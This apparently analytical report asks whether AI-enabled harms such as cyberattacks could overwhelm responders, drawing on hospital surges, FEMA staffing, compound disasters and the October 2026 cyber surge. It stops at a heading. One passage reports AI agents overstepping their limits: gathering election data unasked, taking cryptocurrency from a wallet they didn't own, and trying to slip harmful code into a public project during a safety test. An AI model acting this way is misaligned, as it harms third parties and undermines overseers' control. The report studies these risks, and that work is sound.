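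Hospitals can also absorb a surge without relying on patients to stay away. In Los Angeles, the extra risk of death disappeared quickly after the winter surge as the health system directed resources to the facilities that needed them, although patient numbers were also falling. NIH, the US medical research agency, suggests that hospitals could track the surge index to divert patients or ask for help earlier. Postponing routine care frees capacity too, but some patients get sicker while they wait.

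### Four disasters in ten weeks

Disaster agencies usually have to send help over much longer distances. Between late August and October 2017, Hurricane Harvey struck Texas, Irma struck Florida and the Caribbean, Maria struck Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, and wildfires burned across northern California. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to respond to all of them.

FEMA began its 2017 disaster response with about a third fewer staff than it needed, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Report Says Lack of Staff, Resources, Planning Hurt FEMA's 2017 Disaster Response* (2018). *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that by October, 54% of the staff FEMA had deployed were working in roles for which they didn't hold its "Qualified" title. FEMA moved staff to the Caribbean from other disasters,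 and was slow to get people to the California fires because most of its workforce was already dealing with hurricanes. A shortage of contractors to clear debris also delayed the first step of rebuilding.

The effect of the overlap is easiest to see in the Caribbean territories, where Irma and Maria arrived two weeks apart. GAO lists what federal agencies had in place just before each storm:

| In Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands | Before Irma | Before Maria |
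|---|---|---|
| Search-and-rescue staff | 1,430 | 276 |
| Generators | 24 | 4 |
| Litres of water | 2 million | About 700,000 |
| Meals | 1 million | About 1.6 million |
| Federal workers | 2,257 | 2,763 |

The agencies had far fewer rescuers and much less water in place for Maria, although they had more meals and slightly more workers. Both the supplies and the staff fell far short of what was needed. The Army Corps of Engineers eventually had to install more than 1,700 emergency generators, compared with 310 after Hurricane Katrina.

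Overload was only part of the trouble in Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria would have been very hard to deal with even in a quiet year. Supplies had to cross an ocean, and the territory wasn't well prepared for a Category 5 hurricane. The storm also cut off power and communications and put much of the local government out of action, so FEMA had to do work that a state would normally do. GAO measured shortages and delays, but we can't tell from these how many people would have been better off if Harvey and Irma hadn't struck.

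The mainland response went better. According to the Press Herald's summary, GAO concluded that FEMA generally carried out its duties there as expected. GAO credits the exercises FEMA and the states had held in earlier years, the staff and supplies they had moved into place beforehand, and officials who already knew each other. In Texas, Florida and California, FEMA was also supporting state agencies that were still functioning.

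### How many people are free to go?

FEMA now publishes a figure that most responders don't, the share of its field workforce available for a new disaster. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, from September 2025, gives the share at the start of each hurricane season:

| Year | Share of field staff available |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% |
| 2022 | 34% |
| 2023 | 24% |
| 2024 | 17% |
| 2025 | 12% |

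GAO's 2026 report gives the share of staff available in 2025 as 15%, which doesn't change the trend much. The share was low in June 2024 mainly because staff were already in the field for more than 80 earlier disasters and emergencies. Hurricanes Helene and Milton then struck within two weeks of each other. By 1 November, only 4% of staff were available. Of the 2,585 people whose job is to help survivors apply for aid, nine were available.

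A low share of available staff shows how little capacity is left for the next disaster. It doesn't prove that anyone is getting poor help, because the unavailable staff are mostly busy helping people. In late 2024, though, FEMA showed clear signs of overload. It sent out employees who weren't fully trained, and they had to pass difficult applications to experienced colleagues, who fell behind under the extra work. By December, about 500,000 applications were waiting. Rudolph and Repenning's model has a similar feedback loop, in which a backlog slows people down and therefore grows.

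Other agencies were strained too. The Environmental Protection Agency has no staff who work only on natural disasters, so it sends the people who normally deal with oil and chemical spills, and their usual work piles up. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, it removed hazardous materials from homes within its 30-day deadline, though a job of that size usually takes two to four months. The cleanup was a success, but staff burned out, and many reached their annual limit on overtime pay only months into the year.

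More than 4,300 employees left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, about 17% of its workforce, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). When floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, survivors who phoned FEMA faced long waits and unanswered calls because the agency had cut its extra call-centre support by about half. For the 2026 season, FEMA expected about 240 volunteers from other agencies, down from 600 in 2025 and about 1,290 for Hurricanes Helene and Milton.

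GAO doesn't say what share of staff was available in 2026, but it considers the risk of a shortage similar to or greater than in 2024. FEMA has had some relief: it resumed hiring for priority jobs in May, and in September a federal judge ruled against a plan to halve its workforce, as Williams (2026) reported in *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half was unlawful*. Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, and by the end of the month President Trump had approved aid for individuals in eight counties, as Sexton (2026) reported in *Trump OKs individual FEMA assistance for eight Florida counties hit by Isaias*. The aid approval doesn't show whether the smaller agency could handle two more hurricanes like Helene and Milton.

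### What other responders can learn

Hospitals and FEMA both ran short of trained people and moved staff from other work to fill the gaps. Any responder whose cases need skilled judgement is likely to do the same, including a security firm with more victims than it can help. The other work may then be delayed, with an operation postponed or a chemical spill left uninspected, perhaps without anyone connecting the delay to the surge.

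Harm from AI incidents probably also rises gradually as responders become overloaded, as hospital deaths do. A doctor with twice as many patients gives each of them less attention, so the harm starts before anyone is turned away. The example of the hundred incidents left this out because it treated each case as either handled or not. A responder that reports only how many cases it has refused will miss it too.

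The 30% increase in deaths applies to one disease in one country over six months and doesn't predict the size of the effect elsewhere. A company that waits a week for help with a cyberattack may lose a week's sales, or nothing if it has good backups. Someone would have to measure those losses separately.

Digital response also depends less on location than medical care does. A patient has to be near a bed, and an ambulance can't be in two towns at once, but a security specialist in Singapore can often work on a hospital's computers in Ohio, and engineers can copy a software fix to thousands of victims. So digital responders should cope better than hospitals with a surge in one place.

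But hospitals can help each other partly because their surges come at different times. Some of the veterans' hospitals peaked in March 2020 and others in July, so in principle a quiet one could take patients from a busy one. If a single software flaw exposes companies everywhere on the same day, there may be no region with responders to spare.

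## What makes separate harms arrive together?

Harms sometimes coincide by chance, but often one sets off another or they have a common cause. Climate scientists study such combinations as compound events. *The growth in compound weather and climate event research* (Brett, White and colleagues, 2025) describes an early disagreement over whether the events had to be linked. A 2014 definition required statistical dependence, meaning that one event changes the probability of another, so it excluded cases such as two rainstorms with unrelated causes that flood the same town a week apart. Most researchers now use a 2018 definition, which covers any combination of hazards or their causes that contributes to risk for society or the environment.

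The broader definition suits responders because two unrelated emergencies can keep them as busy as two related ones. Dependence between emergencies affects how often responders will face both at once.

### Four types of compound event

Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues (2020), in *A typology of compound weather and climate events*, distinguish four types:

1. Preconditioned: earlier conditions make a hazard more damaging. In a presentation of the typology, Zscheischler and colleagues give the example of the north-eastern United States in 2010, when a warm spring brought trees into leaf early. A frost in May then damaged the young leaves and stripped some trees bare.
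2. Multivariate: several hazards or causes combine to produce an impact. In Russia in 2010, a long drought intensified a heatwave that killed 55,000 people and destroyed a third of the grain harvest, according to climatechange.ie's *Doubling down*.
3. Temporally compounding: one hazard follows another. A run of storms flooded southern England in the winter of 2013–14 and led to insured losses of £451 million, as de Ruiter, Couasnon and colleagues (2020), in *Why We Can No Longer Ignore Consecutive Disasters*, report.
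4. Spatially compounding: hazards in several connected places add up to a larger impact. During Australia's Black Summer of 2019–20, bushfires burned in many regions that relied on the same emergency services. National losses exceeded A$10 billion, according to ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *What is a spatially compounding event in weather and climate*.

Some disasters fit more than one type. In Pakistan in 2022, a heatwave dried the soil, which then absorbed less water. The heat also melted glaciers, adding water to rivers that were already swollen. The monsoon then brought nearly 190% of normal rainfall in July and August. PreventionWeb reports that the floods affected more than 33 million people and caused more than $30 billion in losses.

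The parts of a compound event don't have to be extreme. California's rainfall in 2014 was low but not a record low, and unusual heat made the drought extreme. A planner who compared only the rainfall with past records would have underestimated the danger. A single-incident test has a similar weakness, because it leaves out whatever else is happening at the time.

Researchers have studied multivariate events far more than temporally or spatially compounding events, the types that most resemble two hundred cyberattacks in a week. Of the 388 events that Brett and colleagues catalogued, 72% were purely multivariate, 12% temporally compounding and 4% spatially compounding.

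### Once in 10,000 years or once in 500

Suppose a coastal town has a 1% chance of a severe river flood in any year, and a 1% chance of a severe storm surge from the sea. If the two are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, which is once in 10,000 years on average.

The same storm can cause both a river flood and a surge. Suppose each has a 1% chance of hitting a town in a given year. If a surge also happens in a fifth of the years with a river flood, the chance of both is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. The town should then expect both in the same year once in 500 years, twenty times as often as if the two were independent.

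Planners couldn't find the mistake by checking flood and surge records separately. The surge could still happen once in 100 years on average if its chance in years without a river flood was about 0.8%. Planners would have to compare the two records, but a century of records would probably contain no year with both events.

A common cause can harm distant places at the same time. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can bring drought to North America, South Africa and north-eastern Brazil, so that maize harvests fail in all three. Kornhuber and colleagues, whose results Zscheischler and colleagues reproduce, measured a similar link between heatwaves. In summer weeks with one pattern of the jet stream, a band of strong winds high in the atmosphere, parts of North America, western Europe and western Asia were 22 times as likely to have extreme heat simultaneously as in other summer weeks.

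That figure comes from only three events in four decades, two of them under the jet-stream pattern. If one of those two hadn't happened, the same calculation would have given 11. The link may well be real, but its strength is very uncertain.

### A second disaster before recovery from the first

Even unrelated hazards can do more damage if the second strikes while people are recovering from the first. De Ruiter and colleagues call such events consecutive disasters. Haiti was still recovering from tropical cyclones that had hit 18 months earlier when the 2010 earthquake made 1.5 million people homeless.

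Japan had even more disasters in the summer of 2018. An earthquake in Osaka killed four people in June, and floods and landslides soon afterwards killed 246. A heatwave and several storms followed. Typhoon Jebi, the strongest to hit Japan in 25 years, struck in September. A day and a half later, an earthquake in Hokkaido killed at least 41 people and left around three million without power.

The chance of an overlap depends on how long recovery takes. Suppose disasters strike a region independently, once every ten years on average. If recovery takes T years, the chance that another disaster strikes first is:

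1 − e^(−T/10)

The chance of an overlap is about 5% if recovery takes six months and 39% if it takes five years. Overload can lengthen recovery, so it can make the next overlap more likely even if the hazards become no more frequent.

Whether harms arrive together also depends on who is recovering. About twenty cyclones hit the Philippines each year, so the national government deals with consecutive disasters, while a particular village may suffer only one. Similarly, a hospital might suffer one serious cyberattack in ten years, while a national response team goes from one hospital to the next without a break.

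### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) apply similar ideas to the whole world in *Synchronous failure*. They argue that crises in energy, food and finance increasingly coincide because human activity has become very large relative to natural resources, its parts are more closely connected, and people around the world rely on increasingly similar technologies and institutions. Stresses build up and combine until a system can no longer cope, and its failure then spreads to other systems.

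Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June, and American petrol passed $4 a gallon. They suggest that the higher fuel prices made houses in distant suburbs unaffordable for commuters, many of whom defaulted on their mortgages. Banks around the world held securities backed by such mortgages, and after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, they no longer knew which other banks were safe to deal with. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis.

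They add that a worldwide crisis is especially hard to recover from because few unaffected countries are left to send help. But close connections also let help arrive faster after a local failure.

A more popular term is polycrisis, which usually means several crises in different global systems that worsen one another and so do more harm together than they would separately. The term became fashionable at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, where the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the world's troubles as "just history happening".

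The term "polycrisis" is hard to test because people use it in different ways. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026) reports that researchers who interviewed fifty experts identified four perspectives on it. The researchers attribute the confusion partly to policymakers, who made the word a slogan before scholars had settled its meaning. In *The mirage of polycrisis*, Cant (2025) objects that the historian Adam Tooze's version can describe many crises but doesn't explain where they came from or how they interact.

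Synchronous failure has a clearer definition but a related problem. Homer-Dixon and colleagues define overload as stress greater than a system's capacity to cope. They assume that researchers can measure stress and capacity independently, which is a lot to assume for something like world finance. If researchers infer that a system was overloaded only because it failed, no failure could count against the theory. Hospitals and security firms are easier to study because analysts can count staff and cases before anything goes wrong.

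Records from 175 countries show that different kinds of shock, such as floods, epidemics and currency crises, struck the same country in the same year more and more often between 1970 and 2000. The increase then stopped, and in most regions such coincidences became less common. Changes in record-keeping may explain part of this pattern, and a flood and a currency crisis in the same year may be unrelated. Still, the records don't support the idea that crises coincide more often every year.

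### One flaw, one model or one release

In computing, the clearest common cause is a flaw in software that many organisations use. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to spread to organisations in about 150 countries, and it disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. AI played no part in that attack, but a model good at finding flaws could make similar attacks more common.

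A widely used model can also be the shared weakness. If a thousand companies build their customer-service agents on the same model, a trick that makes one agent reveal private data may work on many of the others. An insurer may see the companies as independent because they have different owners and customers in different countries.

Suppose twenty hospitals each have a 5% chance of a serious attack in any month, and local responders can handle four at a time. If the attacks are independent, five or more hospitals will need help in the same month about once in 32 years. Now suppose that in one month in twenty, on average, a shared flaw raises each hospital's chance to 50%, and in other months the chance is about 2.6%. The average is still one attack a month, so a health ministry that budgeted for the average would set aside the same amount in both cases. But five or more hospitals will now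 need help in the same month about once in twenty months.

A new AI capability can have a similar effect by reaching many attackers at the same time. A difficult technique usually spreads gradually among criminals, so defenders may see it a few times before it becomes common. If a publicly available model can do the difficult part, hundreds of gangs could start using the technique in the same month. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers part of this danger, because it includes models that increase the volume of existing attacks.

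But access doesn't guarantee that the attacks will coincide. Gangs still have to choose victims, negotiate ransoms and launder money, and some will be slower than others. A developer also chooses when to release a model, so it can give security firms early access. It loses that control if someone steals the model's weights or another developer publishes a similar model for anyone to download.

### A century of change in a decade

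Rapid progress could bring even unrelated problems together by shortening the time between them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make this argument by asking readers to imagine the scientific, technological and social changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that speed, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, leaving President Kennedy much less time to decide what to do.

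MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make technology advance at something like this speed. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, growth at anything like that rate would greatly increase the total. They argue this could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, even though discoveries tend to get harder to make. Governments would then face several "grand challenges" in quick succession, including new weapons of mass destruction, attempts to seize power with AI's help, and decisions about the moral status of digital minds.

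The danger is that problems will appear faster while governments deal with them no faster than before. Suppose one major new problem appears each year and governments take three years to deal with each. On average, they have three open problems. If problems appear ten times as often and each still takes three years, they have thirty. If governments also work ten times as fast, the average returns to three.

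One objection is that much of research isn't thinking. Clinical trials take months or years because patients have to live with a treatment for that long, and factories take time to build. If more than a tenth of the time needed to develop a technology goes on steps that AI can't shorten, that technology can't arrive ten times sooner, however fast AI makes the other steps. Researchers could run more trials in parallel, so total progress might still accelerate a great deal. Software is much less limited by slow steps because AI can often test an idea in minutes, so problems such as cyberattacks may start arriving faster well before new medicines do.

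Another objection is that AI will also help people deal with the problems, and governments could leave the hard decisions until they have better AI advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some decisions will come before the advice is good enough, and that some opportunities will close early. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on limits on a weapon before one of them has it. This reply is persuasive for decisions that are hard to reverse, but less so for ordinary fraud or ransomware, where a government can try a policy and change it the following year.

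The compressed-century argument also gives only partial support to people who want frameworks to count moderate harms. Most of the grand challenges are potential catastrophes, so the argument mainly implies that several catastrophes might need attention at once. It supports the claim of overload from moderate harms only if those harms also speed up and need the same responders.

### Where weather is a poor guide

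Attackers, unlike hurricanes, can choose when to strike. They can wait for a holiday weekend, when a hospital has few technicians on duty, or for a week when security firms are already busy. Attacks can therefore coincide because responders are overloaded. Attackers also change their methods when defenders learn to stop them, so last year's attacks may be a poor guide to how closely linked next year's will be.

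De Ruiter and colleagues include cases in which one hazard makes another less likely. A well-publicised attack can have this effect when it leads other organisations to fix the same flaw. But defenders don't always act quickly enough. Microsoft had released a fix for the WannaCry flaw about two months before the attack, but many hospitals hadn't installed it.

The largest difference is that AI can increase response capacity as well as the number of attacks. A model that finds software flaws for criminals can also find them for software companies, and it can help a response team work out what an intruder has done. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more, and on which of them benefits first.

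Suppose a response team receives five cases a week and can close ten. In January, AI triples the number of cases to fifteen a week, but the team doesn't get tools that triple its capacity to thirty until July. In the long run the team is better off, because its spare capacity has risen from five cases a week to fifteen. But by July it has a backlog of about 130 cases, which takes almost nine more weeks to clear. If the team had received the same tools in January, it would have had no backlog.

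## Have AI-enabled harms overwhelmed responders yet?

On 29 October 2026 alone, the Israeli security firm Sygnia turned away as many hacked companies as it had from January to June. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, said its teams had no time for new cases. The callers included a cryptocurrency company, an American firm facing a ransom demand and several European businesses. People in the industry call that month "Black October". Black October is the closest real event so far to the invented week of two hundred attacks, which makes it the best available test of the overload claim.

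The fullest evidence comes from Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), a survey of 16 companies that respond to attacks, sell technology or insure against losses. Most reported large increases in October, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%. Claims Journal's reprint of the survey (2026) includes these figures:

| Firm | What it counted | Change in October | Compared with |
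|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Fivefold increase | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Tripled | A year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than doubled | Its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% | A year earlier |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up about two-thirds | A year earlier or a similar period |
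| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% | A year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% | A year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% | A year earlier |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | Flat | A year earlier |

These firms counted different things against different baselines, so averaging their figures wouldn't mean much. But the middle of the range is a rise of about two-thirds. That is enough to explain the refusals, because a team that used to be busy 60% of the time would have no free hours left.

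Calls are a worse measure than incidents because a victim that can't get help from one firm will call another. If every victim has to try four firms, the industry receives four calls per victim. This could explain part of the threefold rise in requests at Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google. It could also explain part of GuidePoint's fivefold increase, though those calls came from regular customers, who had less reason to try other firms.

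### The firms that saw no surge

Rapid7's incident count rose, but the number of severe incidents stayed level. Its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, and described the 41% rise as part of "a year-long climb in volume". Growth of just under 3% a month compounds to 41% in a year, so steady growth could explain the figure without anything unusual happening in October.

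Cisco's figure is harder to explain that way. With growth of 3% a month, October's count would have been only about 15% above the year's average, but Cisco's count was more than double its average.

Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier, but its billable hours rose by 23%. Each case was therefore taking longer, which would not appear in a count of incidents. A team that was already busy 80% of the time would be busy 98% of the time after such an increase, and small bursts of cases would then cause very long delays.

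Other responders described the same change in more dramatic terms. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks now needed teams of five to 20 for investigations that one consultant used to handle. Demand for the company's response team had risen by double digits in six weeks, and its subcontractors were also at capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Rapid7's steady count of severe incidents. The two companies may have different customers, or Palo Alto may have been describing its hardest cases.

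The evidence therefore supports a shortage at many firms, but not at all of them. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, also notes that not all firms agreed. If Huntress had free staff on 29 October, some of the companies that Sygnia refused could have gone there. They may not have, because a company in the middle of a ransom demand doesn't have a list of which firms are free.

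### Who gets help when firms are full

In early November, executives at Mandiant (another Google company), CrowdStrike and Kroll told NBC News that some organisations had asked for emergency help and been refused, according to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026). NBC gave no count. Le Fil IA's *submergées par les cyberattaques, les pontes de la cybersécurité refusent des clients* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the interviews, attributes to Mandiant's technology chief, Charles Carmakal, the stronger claim that response firms were declining most of the companies that approached them. He compared it to reporting a house fire and hearing from one fire station after another that it had no crew to send.

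*Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reported a similar shortage on 19 November. Over one weekend, Greg Davison took calls from companies that had suffered AI-enabled attacks, and found that the response firms he rang on their behalf were at capacity. The shortage had evidently lasted beyond October.

Response firms can't expand quickly. Mandiant's investigators spent more than 500,000 hours on incidents in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), or the work of about 280 people at 1,800 hours a year each. Palo Alto moved employees from other projects into incident response, as hospitals and disaster agencies do with their staff. The insurance broker Marsh said in November that incidents were increasing faster than firms could hire and train responders.

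Security firms may not take the most urgent cases first, because they also have contracts to honour. Marsh said that clients with a retainer, an agreement to provide help when needed, may get priority. Organisations without one may get help only if a firm has time. Even firms on an insurer's list of approved responders aren't guaranteed to be free. So a small hospital without a contract could wait behind a retailer that has one, even if the hospital's case is more urgent.

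### One flaw in most of the web

Part of October's workload came from two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers using AI models found the flaws, both of which were about ten years old. Some European governments took websites offline on 21 October. Lake (2026), in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the same day that it had seen no attackers using the flaws. Five days later, CISA listed them as in active use and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems.

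The flaws created work even for organisations that nobody had attacked. Sabin reports that staff at the security company Armadin spent days checking hundreds of supposed attack methods, many of which didn't work, because customers wanted to know whether they were exposed. False alarms use up response capacity, as real attacks do. Ivanti, a software company with little exposure to the flaws, also had a busy week.

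Unlike criminals who use AI to cause harm, the researchers were trying to make websites safer, and attackers might have found the flaws later without telling anyone. But the discovery gave a very large number of organisations the same urgent job in the same week.

### Repairs that caused outages

Rushed repairs can also cause damage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists several failures in November. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on the 11th. On the 13th, a fault in a Federal Aviation Administration network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems on the 17th.

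The best evidence of a link to AI concerns the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to restart after staff installed fixes for the PHP flaws. The NSA itself cited routine maintenance, which is compatible with his explanation. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also cites a newspaper report that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had contributed to some of the outages.

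The other failures have less to do with AI. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI agents weren't the cause. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the aviation agency flooded an older system with data while replacing old copper wire with fibre-optic cable. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained anything.

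In eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026), Senator Mark Warner offered the most plausible general account of the outages. In his account, AI tools find weaknesses faster, so companies and agencies feel pressure to fix them immediately, often all at once, on systems that weren't built for that pace. But the article also mentions old equipment, cuts in maintenance staff and reliance on a few large cloud companies, all of which could cause outages without AI.

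Large outages were no more common than usual. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that the tracking service Downdetector recorded three major outages in 30 days, when five is typical. Walker also reports that Downdetector received nearly six million problem reports from Americans in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. The timing of the outages mattered more than the monthly total to anyone trying to fly, pay a bill and read their email that week, but it doesn't show that the people repairing the systems were overloaded.

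### More than 100,000 recorded flaws

PHP was one case in a much larger increase in recorded software flaws. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice as many as in all of 2025. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

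Attackers used about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, up from fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The share they used held steady, at 1.4% in 2026, but far more flaws were recorded that year. The count doesn't measure harm, since criminals may use one flaw against a single company and another against ten thousand.

The 98.6% of flaws that attackers don't use also create work, because a hospital technician who sees a new flaw doesn't know whether attackers will use it. Someone has to check whether the hospital runs the affected software, decide how urgent the repair is, and install it without breaking anything else.

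Software maintainers also have a backlog. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine reported VulnCheck's count of 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some of the rest may be recent or minor, and a fix may exist before anyone updates the ledger. Still, this is the closest thing to a visible queue in the autumn's evidence, and cases arrived much faster than people closed them.

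Most of the flaws waiting to be fixed existed before AI found them, so they aren't new dangers. Finding a flaw helps once someone fixes it. Until then, the affected system's safety depends on attackers, who have similar tools, not finding the flaw too.

### Tens of thousands of agent incidents

AI developers have a backlog too. On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the industry, relayed the report in the post *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* and called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. Most of the incidents weren't known to have caused harm outside the companies, but Marcus reasonably asked about the others.

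The word "incident" covers very different events. Lake describes a Claude model that collected public vote totals from the state of Georgia while working on an internal statistics project, though no one had asked it to. An OpenAI agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it didn't own, but the coins came from a test network and had little value. In a more worrying case, another Claude agent tried to get harmful code into an unrelated public software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The project's volunteers rejected the code.

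Whether tens of thousands of these incidents would overload reviewers depends on how long each takes to review. If there were 30,000 and each took an hour, one person would need about 17 years to review them all, and a team of a hundred would need two months. If software could safely dismiss 95% of them, one person could review the rest in ten months. A developer with thousands of employees could manage any of these workloads. The danger is that a serious incident might sit unread among the trivial ones for weeks, and the total number of incidents doesn't show whether that happened.

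### Hotlines, courts and disaster agencies

Outside cybersecurity, there is good evidence that AI-related workloads are rising and good evidence that responders are overloaded, but the two come from different places. The US hotline for online child sexual abuse, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 a year earlier. These were roughly one in 300 of the about 20.5 million reports the hotline received in 2024, and the count doesn't show how many reports investigators were able to follow up.

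The Crown Court in England and Wales is overloaded, with almost 80,000 open cases in autumn 2025, about twice as many as before the pandemic. The usual explanations are the pandemic, a barristers' strike and too few court sitting days. FEMA had half a million applications waiting in 2024 because of hurricanes. Neither backlog is evidence about AI, but both would make it harder for these institutions to absorb AI-related cases later.

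### How much of October was due to AI?

AI certainly enabled some of the harm. On 25 September, a hacker set AI agents to work on more than 1,200 websites. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). The AI use cost about $5,000, or $50 per break-in. If each company needed a response team, one person created about 100 cases for responders.

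CrowdStrike documented a second campaign, which began on 17 October and ran for 11 days. It targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, but CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the intruders at only nine. Counting all 200 as victims would overstate the work for responders by a factor of about twenty.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tally of published reports, lists 177 attacks with stated or suspected AI use in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200, or two and a half times the 2025 figure. AI also reportedly did part of the attack work itself in a larger share of cases, 79 of the 177 in 2026 compared with 13 of the 80 in 2025.

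The tally can't supply the missing percentage, though. It counts only published operations, so more press attention would raise the total even if attackers did nothing new. It counts each operation once, whether it hit one company or a hundred. Only 57 of its 289 entries since 2023 come from two or more independent publishers.

Other causes also contributed in October. Ransomware gangs were returning from their usual summer lull, according to a consultant at GuidePoint. Mandiant found in its investigations of 2025 attacks that human mistakes and organisational weaknesses still caused most successful break-ins, despite attackers' growing use of AI. EconoTimes concluded in mid-November that the reports did not show that AI explained the wider workload.

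Capacity was also low before the surge. The Daily Herald had already described an internal memo that put vacancies in key areas of CISA at about 40%. Victims see the same shortage of responders whether attacks have increased or a government has stopped hiring.

AI probably accounts for a good part of the rise, since it appears to have caused some large campaigns and helped to uncover the PHP flaws. These sources don't show whether that part is a quarter or three-quarters. To find out, firms would need to record signs of AI use in every case they handle, including routine ones, and compare the results with those from an earlier period when they searched for such signs just as thoroughly.

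### Do the firms gain from saying so?

Nearly all of the evidence about the shortage comes from companies that sell security services. CrowdStrike advised worried businesses to sign a response contract, which it sells, before they need one. In June, well before the surge, Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Services Market Review* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as a reason for customers to rely more on security services. It also reported a record number of takeovers in the sector in the first quarter, and a company hoping to be bought has some reason to describe demand as overwhelming.

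The firms' commercial interests don't make their accounts false. A firm that turns away a customer loses the fee and may lose the customer to a rival for good, so doing it for publicity would be expensive. Executives at competing firms in several countries also described the same shortage within a few weeks of each other. The firms with the least dramatic figures have the same commercial interests as the rest, which makes their reports more believable. Rapid7, for example, would presumably have sold more if it had told Reuters that severe attacks had soared.

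The incentive is a stronger reason to doubt vague statements than specific ones. Palo Alto gave Reuters no incident figures but described "an acute capacity crunch across the broader industry". Sygnia was more precise, saying it refused as many companies on 29 October as between January and June, but it didn't say how many. That would be extraordinary if the number were 30, but not if it were two. Auditors settled the question of FEMA's staffing, and they could settle this one with Sygnia's call records.

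### What happened to the victims they refused?

The largest gap in the evidence is whether overload increased the harm. To show that it did, someone would have to follow the companies that security firms turned away and compare their losses with those of similar companies that got help. Researchers could do that for hospitals because staff record whether patients live or die. Security firms keep records on the customers they accept, but have little reason to find out what happened to the others.

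The Reuters survey reports the outcome of one case. When the American firm that had asked Sygnia for help with a ransom demand tried to pay, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the firm to wait patiently. The hackers still controlled the firm's systems. So attackers also have a limited capacity to respond, which may have slowed the surge a little.

Even in that case, the cost of the refusal is unknown. Many companies pay ransoms even when they have expert help, and this one may have found another firm. The multiple *k* from the earlier arithmetic, the cost of an unhandled incident relative to a handled one, is also unknown for October as a whole. It could be close to 1 for a company with good backups and a capable technician, and very high for a clinic with neither.

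Some harms from the autumn's attacks are easier to see. VandeHei and Allen mention that hackers attacked supermarket refrigerators across Europe and spoiled millions of dollars' worth of food. Intruders at OpenCode, an AI coding service, broke into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and cost some of them as much as $1,700 each. The attacks caused these moderate harms directly, whereas the overload claim is about the extra harm from waiting for a response.

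### Did the thresholds fail?

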